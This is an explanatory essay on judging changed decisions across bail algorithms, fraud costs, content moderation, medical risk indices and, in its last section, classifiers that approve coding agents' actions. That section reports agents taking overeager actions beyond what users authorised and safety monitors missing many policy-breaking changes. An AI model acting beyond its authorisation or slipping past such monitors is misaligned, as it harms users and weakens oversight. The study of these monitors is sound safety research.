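A court can randomise the advice its judges receive even if it can't release people at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, which needs no deposit.

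The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and nine criminal-history factors. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of them.

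The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. These percentages follow from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint:

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's decision matched the recommendation** | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| **Cash bail when the algorithm recommended it** | 43% | 52% |
| **Cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond** | 15% | 11% |
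| **Cash bail overall** | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the recommendation made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two almost cancelled out. A court that tracked only the overall rate would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. But agreement between the judge and the algorithm rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Since agreement in a case can change only if the decision does, the recommendations must have flipped at least about 5.6% of decisions, apart from sampling error. The exact flip rate is unknown because each case was decided either with the recommendation or without it, never both ways.

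The researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by misconduct, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. They could observe the first kind but not the second. Randomisation gets round this, because the share of arrestees who would behave if given a signature bond should be about the same in both halves. For each half:

would behave = got a signature bond and behaved + got unnecessary cash bail

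Suppose 560 of every 1,000 arrestees got a signature bond and behaved when the advice was hidden, and 580 did when it was shown. Unnecessary cash bail must then have fallen by 20 per 1,000, although its starting level is unknown. The total number who would behave on a signature bond is also unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison, much as unchanged decisions do when a team labels only the decisions that changed.

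The method requires the advice to affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could see the advice too, so some arrestees may have heard about it, but it is hard to see why that would have changed their behaviour much.

With new crimes as the outcome, neither kind of error fell significantly, and nor did the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, but a plain comparison of two groups this size has a margin of about ±7 percentage points on the total error rate. Adjusting for the arrestees' records would narrow it somewhat. If the advice changed only 6% of decisions, accuracy would have improved by just 6 points even if every change was correct, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

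Replacing the judge with the algorithm would bring back the problem in the two-by-two table. In 195 cases where the judge did not see the algorithm's advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcomes are known. In another 89, the algorithm would have been more lenient than the judge, and nobody knows what those arrestees would have done on a signature bond. The researchers could therefore only bound the difference, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would impose substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, had the same fault.

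Other courts may get different results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The Dane County result looks typical in how much the advice changes decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

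The final report on the Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reports what happened to the arrestees. Among those with the second-highest risk score for new crime, showing judges the recommendation reduced signature bonds from 58% to 45% of cases. Yet over the whole trial, 28% of arrestees whose judge had the recommendation committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Time in jail didn't change significantly either.

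Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The algorithm may not have been good at distinguishing risky arrestees from safe ones, and bail may do little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision affects the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. For the other 95%, changing the decision could count as a correction or a new error under Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition without preventing or causing any crime.

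## Weighing errors by what they cost

In the 100,000-case log, the new configuration catches 500 more violations than the old one and wrongly blocks 500 more harmless cases. To decide whether this is an improvement, the team has to judge how bad each kind of error is.

### Break-even shares

Let *a* be the cost of blocking a harmless case and *b* the cost of allowing a violation. A new block saves b if the case is a violation and costs a if it is harmless. If a share v of the new blocks are violations, the average gain from each is:

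v × b − (1 − v) × a

This is positive when v is greater than a / (a + b). If a share h of releases are harmless, the average gain from a release is h × a − (1 − h) × b, which is positive when h is greater than b / (a + b).

These two fractions are the *break-even shares*. They add up to 1, so the lower the share required for new blocks, the higher the share required for releases. If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful block, new blocks do more good than harm when more than one in six is a violation, but releases do so only when more than five in six are harmless. If the two errors are equally bad, both shares are 50%, and the calculation is the same as counting right decisions.

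Both a and b are differences in cost between a wrong decision and the right one on the same case. If each block takes $2 of staff time, that adds $2 to a, the extra cost of a wrongful block, and subtracts $2 from b, the amount saved by blocking a violation.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. One set of German loan records came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and nothing for a right decision. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash the same whoever the applicant is. The 1 is profit the bank didn't make, so it should be recorded as a gain on loans that customers repay. Elkan shows that the published costs give wrong totals when the bank compares different groups of customers. They still work for comparing two configurations on the same applicants, because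 approving a good customer instead of refusing them gains 1 whichever way the 1 is recorded. That comparison goes wrong if the bank counts the 1 twice, as profit on an approval and as a cost of refusal.

### The verdict at different cost ratios

In the log, 600 of the 1,500 new blocks were violations (40%) and 400 of the 500 releases were harmless (80%). Suppose first that a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful block, so a = 1 and b = 5:

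- new blocks: 600 × 5 − 900 × 1 = +2,100
- releases: 400 × 1 − 100 × 5 = −100

The change gains 2,000 overall. The new blocks easily pass their break-even share of 17%, and the releases just miss theirs of 83%. Now suppose that a wrongful block is three times as bad as a missed violation, so a = 3 and b = 1:

- new blocks: 600 × 1 − 900 × 3 = −2,100
- releases: 400 × 3 − 100 × 1 = +1,100

The same 2,000 flips now lose 1,000.

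Only the ratio of b to a affects the verdict. This table sets a at 1, so every figure is in units of one wrongful block:

| Cost of a missed violation | New blocks alone | Releases alone | Whole change | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −700 | +367 | −333 | releases alone |
| 1 | −300 | +300 | 0 | releases alone |
| 2 | +300 | +200 | +500 | whole change |
| 3 | +900 | +100 | +1,000 | whole change |
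| 5 | +2,100 | −100 | +2,000 | new blocks alone |
| 10 | +5,100 | −600 | +4,500 | new blocks alone |

The whole change beats the old configuration at any ratio above 1, but it is the best choice only between 1.5 and 4. Below 1.5, the new blocks do more harm than good, and above 4, the new releases do. Outside the range of 1.5 to 4, a team that considers only keeping the old configuration or making the whole change will miss the better option of adopting just the releases or just the blocks.

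The team can adopt only the new blocks or only the new releases by running both the old and new configurations on each live case. The filter gets only the new blocks if it blocks every case that either configuration would block, and only the releases if it blocks just the cases that both would block. Running both configurations costs more than running one, so when the change consists of several separate edits to the rules, it may be cheaper to find and drop the edit that causes the unwanted changes in decisions.

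The same test works on smaller groups. In an earlier example, 500 of the new blocks scored far above the threshold and 80% of them were violations, while the other 1,000 scored just above it and only 20% were. At a ratio of 3, new blocks break even when 25% of them are violations. The higher-scoring group gains 400 × 3 − 100 = 1,100, and the lower-scoring group loses 800 − 200 × 3 = 200. Raising the threshold to exclude the lower-scoring group would increase the gain from new blocks from 900 to 1,100. At a ratio of 5, both groups produce a gain, so the threshold should stay where it is.

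### From shares to thresholds

As the team makes the score bands narrower, its rule approaches the one Elkan derives for single cases, which is to block a case when its own probability of being a violation is at least a / (a + b). Every threshold therefore implies how bad a wrongful block is relative to a missed violation. If the scores are true probabilities, blocking only at 0.90 and above makes sense when a wrongful block is nine times as bad as a missed violation.

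Scores often aren't true probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.90 are violations. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type once common in spam filters, usually rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find the cut-off by testing, which for a filter means labelling cases near the threshold.

The mix of training cases can also distort scores. Suppose half the cases in a model's training data were violations, but only 2% of cases in live traffic are. A score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. Live traffic has 49 harmless cases for each violation, so the odds fall to 9 to 49 and the true probability is about 16%. Elkan proves the general formula, which assumes that violations and harmless cases each look the same in both settings. At a cost ratio of 5, where the break-even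 share is 17%, a case with that score isn't quite worth blocking.

Sampling error is usually a smaller problem than doubt about the ratio. Suppose the team has labelled enough flips to know each share of corrections to within 5 points. At a ratio of 5, the new blocks are clearly worthwhile, but the team can't tell whether the releases are, because their interval runs from 75% to 85% and includes the break-even share of 83%. The releases would lose 250 at one end of the interval and gain 50 at the other, which is little beside the 2,100 gained from the new blocks. If the ratio could be anything from 3 to 10, the result for the releases could range from a gain of 100 to a loss of 600.

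### Costs that differ from payment to payment

A single pair of costs is a poor fit for fraud, because a stolen $1,000 is worse than a stolen $10. Elkan gives an example in which the costs depend on the size of a card payment, x. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, since it may prevent more fraud and help to catch the criminal. Refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The differences between right and wrong decisions are then:

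- wrongful refusal: a = 20 + 0.02x
- missed fraud: b = 20 + x

The last column of this table adds a third option, which is to pay a person $3 to check the payment. It assumes that the person always gets it right:

| Payment | Wrongful refusal (a) | Missed fraud (b) | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds | A $3 check is the cheapest option between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20.20 | $30 | 40% | 10% and 85% |
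| $100 | $22 | $120 | 15% | 2.5% and 86% |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 3.8% | 0.3% and 92.5% |

A bank without reviewers should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate, and approve a $10 payment with the same risk.

The cost of a wrongful refusal is harder to estimate than the cost of a missed fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes the usual approach as weighing the likely loss from an undetected fraud against the administrative cost of handling a legitimate payment that the system flagged. This leaves out the profit lost when refused customers take their business elsewhere. If a team counted only $3 of staff time for wrongly refusing a $100 payment, instead of Elkan's $22, its break-even share would fall from 15% to about 2%, and it would refuse far too many honest customers. If one in ten wrongly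 refused customers left, and each had been worth $400 in future profit, the average cost of a wrongful refusal would rise by $40, from $22 to $62, and the break-even share would be 34%.

When costs vary, the share of corrections no longer settles whether a group of flips pays. The team has to add up b for each fraudulent payment that the new configuration stops and subtract a for each legitimate one. Suppose again that 600 of the 1,500 new blocks are fraud:

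| Size of the frauds | Size of the legitimate payments | Gain from the new blocks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 600 × $120 − 900 × $22 = +$52,200 |
| $5 | $100 | 600 × $25 − 900 × $22 = −$4,800 |

The second row could occur if criminals were testing stolen cards with tiny purchases. A few large payments can also dominate the total, since one fraud of $50,000 would about equal the whole gain in the first row. A team that labels only a sample should therefore include every very large payment and weight the rest by their chance of selection. It can calculate the total for releases only if it has let through some payments it would otherwise have blocked, because those that stayed blocked have no outcomes.

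The costs also depend on whose losses are counted. Elkan assumes that the bank pays for fraud. If a payment company could pass the whole loss on to the merchant, a missed fraud of $1,000 might cost the company only the $20 benefit of refusing it. Its break-even share would then be 40 / 60, or 67%, instead of 3.8%. The company and the merchant could draw opposite conclusions from the same labelled flips.

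Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are and applying the costs only when the system makes a decision. Other researchers have built case-by-case costs into the training, as in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) and *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020). Keeping the costs separate lets a team that compares configurations revise a cost estimate and recalculate the result without retraining anything.

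### Speech and safety have no agreed price

Most of the costs of fraud are in money. But in content moderation, *a* is the harm of silencing someone who broke no rule and *b* is the harm a violating post does to other people, and there is no accepted way to convert one into the other.

A platform can't avoid choosing between kinds of error by trying harder to be right. In March 2020, Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its automated systems also blocked volunteers organising to sew masks for medical workers, while some scammers' mask adverts kept running. Douek (2021), a legal scholar, uses this example in *Governing Online Speech* and argues that any rule will produce both kinds of error at Facebook's scale, so platforms and regulators should ask what error rates are reasonable and "which kinds of errors should be preferred".

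According to Douek, US free-speech law made that choice long ago, and it errs almost entirely on the side of protecting speech. Courts will strike down a law that restricts too much protected speech even if it also restricts much speech that the government may ban. This treats a as far larger than b. If wrongly silencing someone were 99 times as bad as leaving up a violation, removals would be justified only if more than 99% of them were right. Douek thinks the large platforms have already abandoned this position in practice and should weigh the harms on both sides openly. During the pandemic, for example, they accepted more mistakes than usual because they judged that leaving false health claims up would be worse.

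Many people will object that speech is an individual right, and that a good average doesn't comfort someone who was wrongly silenced. Douek concedes that thinking in error rates seems at odds with the traditional view of rights, but replies that the only alternatives are to restrict speech severely or to leave everything up, and that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision. Courts also distribute errors, through burdens of proof and rules of procedure. This is a good argument for tolerating some mistakes, but a platform can't use it to decide whether the ratio should be 1 or 10.

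A total also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Pluralistic (2022), summarising a later paper by Douek, mentions the removal of Palestinians' posts during violence in Gaza and of Syrians' evidence of war crimes. If most of the 900 wrongful new blocks in the log affected one such group, a team might reasonably reject the change at a ratio that would otherwise favour it. To find out, the team would have to break down the flips by group.

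The harm a mistake does also depends on what the platform does to the post. Douek points out that platforms can label a post, put a warning screen in front of it or limit its circulation instead of removing it, and that adding a link to more information needs fewer procedural safeguards than removing an account. Suppose a warning screen does a tenth of the harm of a wrongful removal and prevents half the harm of a violation. With a = b = 1 for removal, the break-even share falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The 1,500 new blocks, of which 40% are violations, would have a net value of 600 − 900 = −300 as removals and 600 × 0.5 − 900 × 0.1 = 210 as warning screens.

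### Who should set the ratio

If nobody else sets the ratio, the platform does, and the errors may harm it differently than they harm the public. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) argues that regulators make matters worse by pressing platforms to find and remove more content, faster, while leaving wrongful removals to individual complaints that the platform can reject. Suppose the two errors are equally bad for the public, but the law adds a penalty worth 4 for each violation the platform misses. The platform's ratio is then 5, so the new blocks leave it 2,100 better off even though they leave the public 300 worse off.

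Douek wants whoever makes these choices to be much more open about them. There is usually no single right answer about where to draw the line, so public acceptance depends heavily on how a platform arrives at its rules. The platform should therefore explain its reasons and be candid about its error rates. According to Pluralistic's summary of the later paper, Douek criticises regulators for largely ignoring such system-wide choices. They set ever shorter removal deadlines but still expect careful judgement of each post.

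Other legal scholars give more weight to challenges from outside. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023), in *Speech Contestation by Design*, argue that when opaque, data-driven systems set the norms for speech, the public loses a space to dispute those norms. They propose designing moderation to include that space, through an adversarial approach and a separation of functions. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, objects to Douek's contrast between a new "systems" approach and an older scholarship supposedly preoccupied with famous individual cases. That dispute is mainly about how to describe the field. A platform still has to choose a threshold. Individual cases can help it decide how much each kind of error should count by showing what those errors do to people.

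A team without the authority to set the ratio can still present the trade-offs to those who have it. In the log, the new blocks stop 1.5 harmless posts for each violation they catch, and the releases restore four harmless posts for each violation they let through. A policy lead or regulator may find it easier to accept or reject those two trade-offs than to say how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed violation.

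### Reclassified patients

Medical researchers have also argued about counting changed decisions. For years they judged new disease markers mainly by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who will develop the disease than to one who won't. Many promising markers for heart disease barely changed the AUC.

An alternative was to count the patients whom a new marker moves into a different risk category, since doctors often base treatment on those categories. The biostatistician Nancy Cook and colleagues first compared models this way in 2006, in a study of a blood marker in women, according to her web page, *Risk Prediction Modeling*. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) then described these *reclassification tables* more fully. The number of patients who change category is a flip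 count. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) says researchers also need to check whether the changes are accurate.

In 2008, Pencina and colleagues proposed the *net reclassification improvement*, or NRI, which takes the direction of each change into account. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, give the formula, in which an "event" is a patient who develops the disease:

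NRI = (share of events moving up − share moving down) + (share of non-events moving down − share moving up)

With two categories, the NRI is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity. If the log contains 4,000 violations and 96,000 harmless cases, the changes calculated earlier (+12.5 and −0.5 points) give an NRI of +0.12, even though accuracy is flat. Adding the two rates without weights treats a missed violation as 24 times as bad as a wrongful block, because each violation counts for 1/4,000 and each harmless case for 1/96,000. If only one case in 1,250 were a violation, the ratio would be about 1,250.

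Kerr and colleagues show what this can conceal with data on 5,878 people, 209 of whom developed coronary heart disease. The new model adds a measure of calcium in the arteries to the usual risk factors. These are the people it moved across a 10% risk threshold:

| | Developed heart disease | Did not | Share that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moved above 10%** | 49 | 249 | 16% |
| **Moved below 10%** | 9 | 93 | 91% |

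The model made 142 corrections and 258 new errors, yet its net reclassification improvement (NRI) was +0.164. Kerr and colleagues object that the positive NRI hides the surplus of errors. They also warn against the common mistake of reading it as the proportion of patients the model reclassified correctly. The NRI is not a proportion, and its maximum is 2.

But the surplus of errors doesn't show that the calcium measure is harmful. A doctor who treats people at a risk of 10% or more implicitly counts a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. At that ratio, the changes break even when 10% of the moves up and 90% of the moves down are correct. Both groups exceed their threshold, the second only just. The total gain is (49 − 9) × 9 − (249 − 93) = 204, equivalent to avoiding 204 unnecessary treatments.

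In 2011, Pencina and colleagues introduced a *weighted NRI*, which does this calculation. It multiplies the net number of events moving up by the saving from identifying an event, adds the net number of non-events moving down multiplied by the saving from sparing a non-event, and divides the total by the number of patients. Kerr and colleagues prove that the weighted NRI equals the change in *net benefit*, an older measure that subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the benefit of necessary treatment. For the filter, the weighted NRI is the costed sum divided by the number of cases.

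### How the index can favour a worse model

More seriously, the unweighted NRI can be positive when the new model is worse. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated patients. They fitted one model to 419 of the patients using an existing risk score, and another using the same score plus four markers that were pure noise. On the other 9,581 patients, the model with the noise markers predicted less well, with an AUC 0.012 lower. But its two-category NRI was +0.023, and a version of the NRI that counts any change in predicted risk was +0.129. Both were statistically significant.

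They repeated the exercise 100 times with different training samples. The two-category index significantly favoured the useless markers in 82 of the repeats, the category-free index in 62, and the AUC in none.

The problem arises mainly from poor calibration. Hilden and Gerds argue in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* that poorly calibrated models can look better on the NRI. Pepe, Fang and colleagues prove this for one theoretical case with an uninformative marker in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (2013).

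A simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients will develop a disease, and that doctors treat anyone with a risk of 1% or more. A group of 1,000 patients has a true risk of 5%. The old model says 5%, so they get treatment. The new model wrongly says 0.5%, so they don't. Of these patients, 50 will develop the disease and 950 won't:

- NRI = −50 / 1,000 + 950 / 9,000 = +0.056
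- gain at the 99-to-1 ratio that a 1% threshold implies = 950 − 50 × 99 = −4,000

The index shows an improvement even though the new model has made a dangerous mistake. With an event rate of 10%, the index gives missed cases only nine times the weight of unnecessary treatments, while the threshold implies a weight of 99 times. Perfect labels wouldn't help, because every patient's outcome in the example is already known.

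Defenders of the NRI replied that researchers should fix the calibration first. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) put this argument in their title, *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. According to Cook, they suggested that researchers who want to isolate the value of one marker in a new group of patients may need to recalibrate both models before comparing them. This is reasonable for studying a marker but less useful for choosing between two finished models, because patients will receive the predictions with any calibration errors included. Cook says that such comparisons must assess calibration as well. A filter team is normally choosing between finished models too.

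Another defence concerns the "absolute" index that Alba and colleagues had recommended as an alternative. This index subtracts new errors from corrections and divides by the number of patients. Leening and Pencina (2018) answered in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index* that it makes sense only for a treatment threshold of exactly 50%. In preventing heart disease, a change that missed nine people who will have a heart attack or stroke would count as an improvement by this index if it spared ten others unnecessary treatment. American guidelines recommend a threshold of 7.5% for cholesterol treatment, which implies that a missed case is 12.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (92.5 / 7.5).

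They are right about the absolute index, and the same objection applies to judging a filter by accuracy alone. But the original NRI also uses the wrong ratio unless the treatment threshold matches the event rate. In the calcium study, the absolute index implies a ratio of 1, the original NRI implies 27, and the 10% threshold implies 9.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Leening and Pencina want researchers to report results for events and non-events separately, so that readers can apply their own weights, and they accept net benefit as a summary. Kerr and colleagues prefer the change in net benefit if there has to be a single number. Meanwhile, researchers often misused the NRI. *Net reclassification improvement* (2014), a review of 67 articles in leading medical journals, found incomplete reporting, incorrect calculations and frequent misinterpretation.

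### Decision curves

Net benefit still requires a cost ratio, and doctors and patients may disagree about it. *Decision-curve analysis* calculates net benefit over a range of treatment thresholds instead of choosing one. At a threshold t, the formula is:

net benefit = (events treated − non-events treated × t / (1 − t)) / all patients

The curve for each model appears beside the results of treating everyone and treating nobody. Kerr and colleagues' table of reclassified patients contains enough information to calculate two points on the curves for the calcium study. The figures are per 1,000 people, in units of one correctly treated case:

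| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Treat nobody | Treat everyone | Old model | Model with calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 0 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −71.6 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

The calcium measure helps at both thresholds, by 2.7 and 3.9 cases per 1,000 people. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted the models to the same people they tested them on.

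Poor calibration can inflate the NRI, but it lowers net benefit. Cook warns that a badly miscalibrated model may do more harm than good, particularly at thresholds far from the event rate.

A filter team can draw the same curves if it has scores from both configurations and a suitable sample of labelled cases, with "block everything" and "allow everything" as the two reference lines. The threshold for each configuration then changes with the cost ratio, whereas the earlier table for the log kept both thresholds fixed. If one configuration's curve is higher at every ratio that anyone involved would defend, the team can choose it without agreeing on a single ratio. If the curves cross within that range, the choice depends on the ratio, and labelling more cases won't resolve it.

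## Automated approval of AI agents' actions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Such agents have usually had to ask the developer before doing anything risky. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting a second model approve these actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this is now the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

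In the new configuration, a classifier replaces the person who approved or refused the agent's requests, so a new block is a request that the classifier refuses but the person would have approved. Both companies published figures to support the change, but only some of those figures measure whether the decisions improved.

### OpenAI's 720 requests

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, where it can edit project files and run local commands without asking. It needs approval to do anything outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the new system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

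| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex would have stopped 720 times with manual approval but stopped three times with the automated reviewer, which fits OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions. That figure measures how much work the change saves people. A reviewer that approved every request would score even better, because Codex would never have to stop.

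The approval rate comes closer to counting changed decisions. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in March 2026. The other 0.9% are new blocks. The comparison leaves out requests that users refused, so it can't show whether the reviewer would have approved any of them.

The researchers treat this rate as a measure of usability, which makes sense if the users were right. But they warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, through inexperience or fatigue. If a user approved a command that would have deleted important data and the reviewer denied it, the denial would correct a mistake but still lower the approval rate. The four cases in which Codex found a safer way don't show whether the denials were correct, since a harmless action may also have an alternative.

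Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's internal traffic, so the researchers tested the reviewer separately on synthetic ones. It denied 90.3% of a set of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. The labels for these cases come from how the researchers built them and don't depend on what a user clicked.

Whether the seven denials were mostly right depends on how common dangerous requests are. Take a hundred snapshots like the one above, with 72,000 requests and 700 denials. Suppose that users would have approved every request, and that the reviewer catches 90.3% of the real dangers too:

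| Share of requests that are dangerous | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Denials that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 650 | 70 | 50 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 7 | 635 | 9% |

In the first row, the reviewer makes 600 more correct decisions than the users did. In the second, it makes 570 fewer. The approval rate and the number of interruptions are the same in both.

Users can supply some of the missing labels. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a command that lets a user approve a denied action for one retry. Frequent overrides would suggest many false alarms, but overrides, like appeals in content moderation, don't help identify dangerous requests that the reviewer allowed.

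### Anthropic's false alarms and misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the company's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

To calculate a false positive rate, someone has to check whether the blocked actions were harmless. At 0.4% of 10,000 actions, there would be only about 40 to check. If 10 of them were dangerous, the rate would fall to 0.3%. Labelling the other 9,960 would hardly change the rate, though it could reveal dangers that the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't explain how it labelled the 10,000 actions. If it assumed that ordinary traffic was harmless, the 0.4% is a block rate, and any dangerous actions the classifier caught were counted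 as mistakes.

These figures also don't show that Anthropic's classifier raises fewer false alarms than OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it received in the snapshot, but only 0.07% of all the agent's actions. Anthropic's system, auto mode, also allows many actions without consulting the classifier, so its rate depends heavily on whether the 10,000 included those actions.

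The 17% is 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of a model that reviews code. The test set contains only problems that people had already found, so it can't show whether the model's new findings are correct.

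Whether the nine misses count against the change depends on what the classifier replaces. For users who had turned off approvals altogether, the 43 actions it blocked are corrections, and the nine misses leave them no worse off. For a careful person who would have refused all 52, the nine misses are new errors. Anthropic likewise calls auto mode a substantial improvement for the first group and arguably a regression for the second.

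The classifier has two stages, and the second reviews only actions the first has blocked, so it can only release actions. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 100,000 actions the second stage correctly releases about 8,100 and wrongly releases about 10. By the break-even rule, it is worthwhile unless a missed danger is nearly 800 times as bad as a wrongful block. That estimate is rough because the 10 wrong releases are calculated from the same 52 cases.

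### The same classifier on harder cases

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling a user's stale computing jobs. Some requests identified the target more clearly than others, and a written policy set which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes. Of the 142 that broke the policy, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%.

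This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Also, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. On the other 160, the classifier missed 70% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

Labelling the actions also required some judgement, even with a written policy. A language model compared each action with the policy, and a human who checked 50 of its classifications agreed with 44.

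Ji and colleagues also ran the requests without any approval step. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. The number rose by five in one category and fell by one in another, so at least six results changed. McNemar's z is therefore at most 4 / √6 ≈ 1.6, and chance could explain the improvement. This result is little evidence about the current version, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

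### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares people's decisions with the classifier's. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

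The testers refused 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two policies disagreed on 806 commands, a flip rate of 77%. Every command was dangerous by design, so even without reviewing the flips, we know that all 800 new blocks are corrections and all 6 newly allowed commands are new errors. The share of dangerous commands caught rose from 13.6% to 89%, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

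The table also shows that a user's approval can be a misleading label. If Anthropic had measured its classifier only against commands that the testers approved, as OpenAI did with its users, the approval rate would have been 110 out of 910, or 12%. The classifier would have looked unusable because it caught 800 dangers that the testers missed.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If the 1,053 prompts repeated a few dozen commands, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

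Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed level. The gain from replacing a person with the classifier therefore depends on how many prompts that person would otherwise have faced.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands (the 116 in the second column). Testers had also approved 110 of these, so they don't appear among the flips.

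### Why harmless cases matter too

Every command in Anthropic's study was dangerous, so a filter that blocked everything would have outperformed auto mode, with 910 corrections and no new errors. For the same reason, the study couldn't measure how often the testers or the classifier would refuse a harmless command.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, show how much a test can miss when it contains only forbidden actions. They present the same operation with different evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after someone withdraws that authority. In one comparison, a small language model reviewed 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests using two answer formats:

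| Answer format | Forbidden requests blocked | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with a required structure | 80 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| The same, with software enforcing the structure | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

The two formats look equally good on the forbidden requests. But with the first format, 58 of the 80 blocks happened because the system couldn't read the model's answer and stopped the operation by default. The same fault also stopped many permitted requests.

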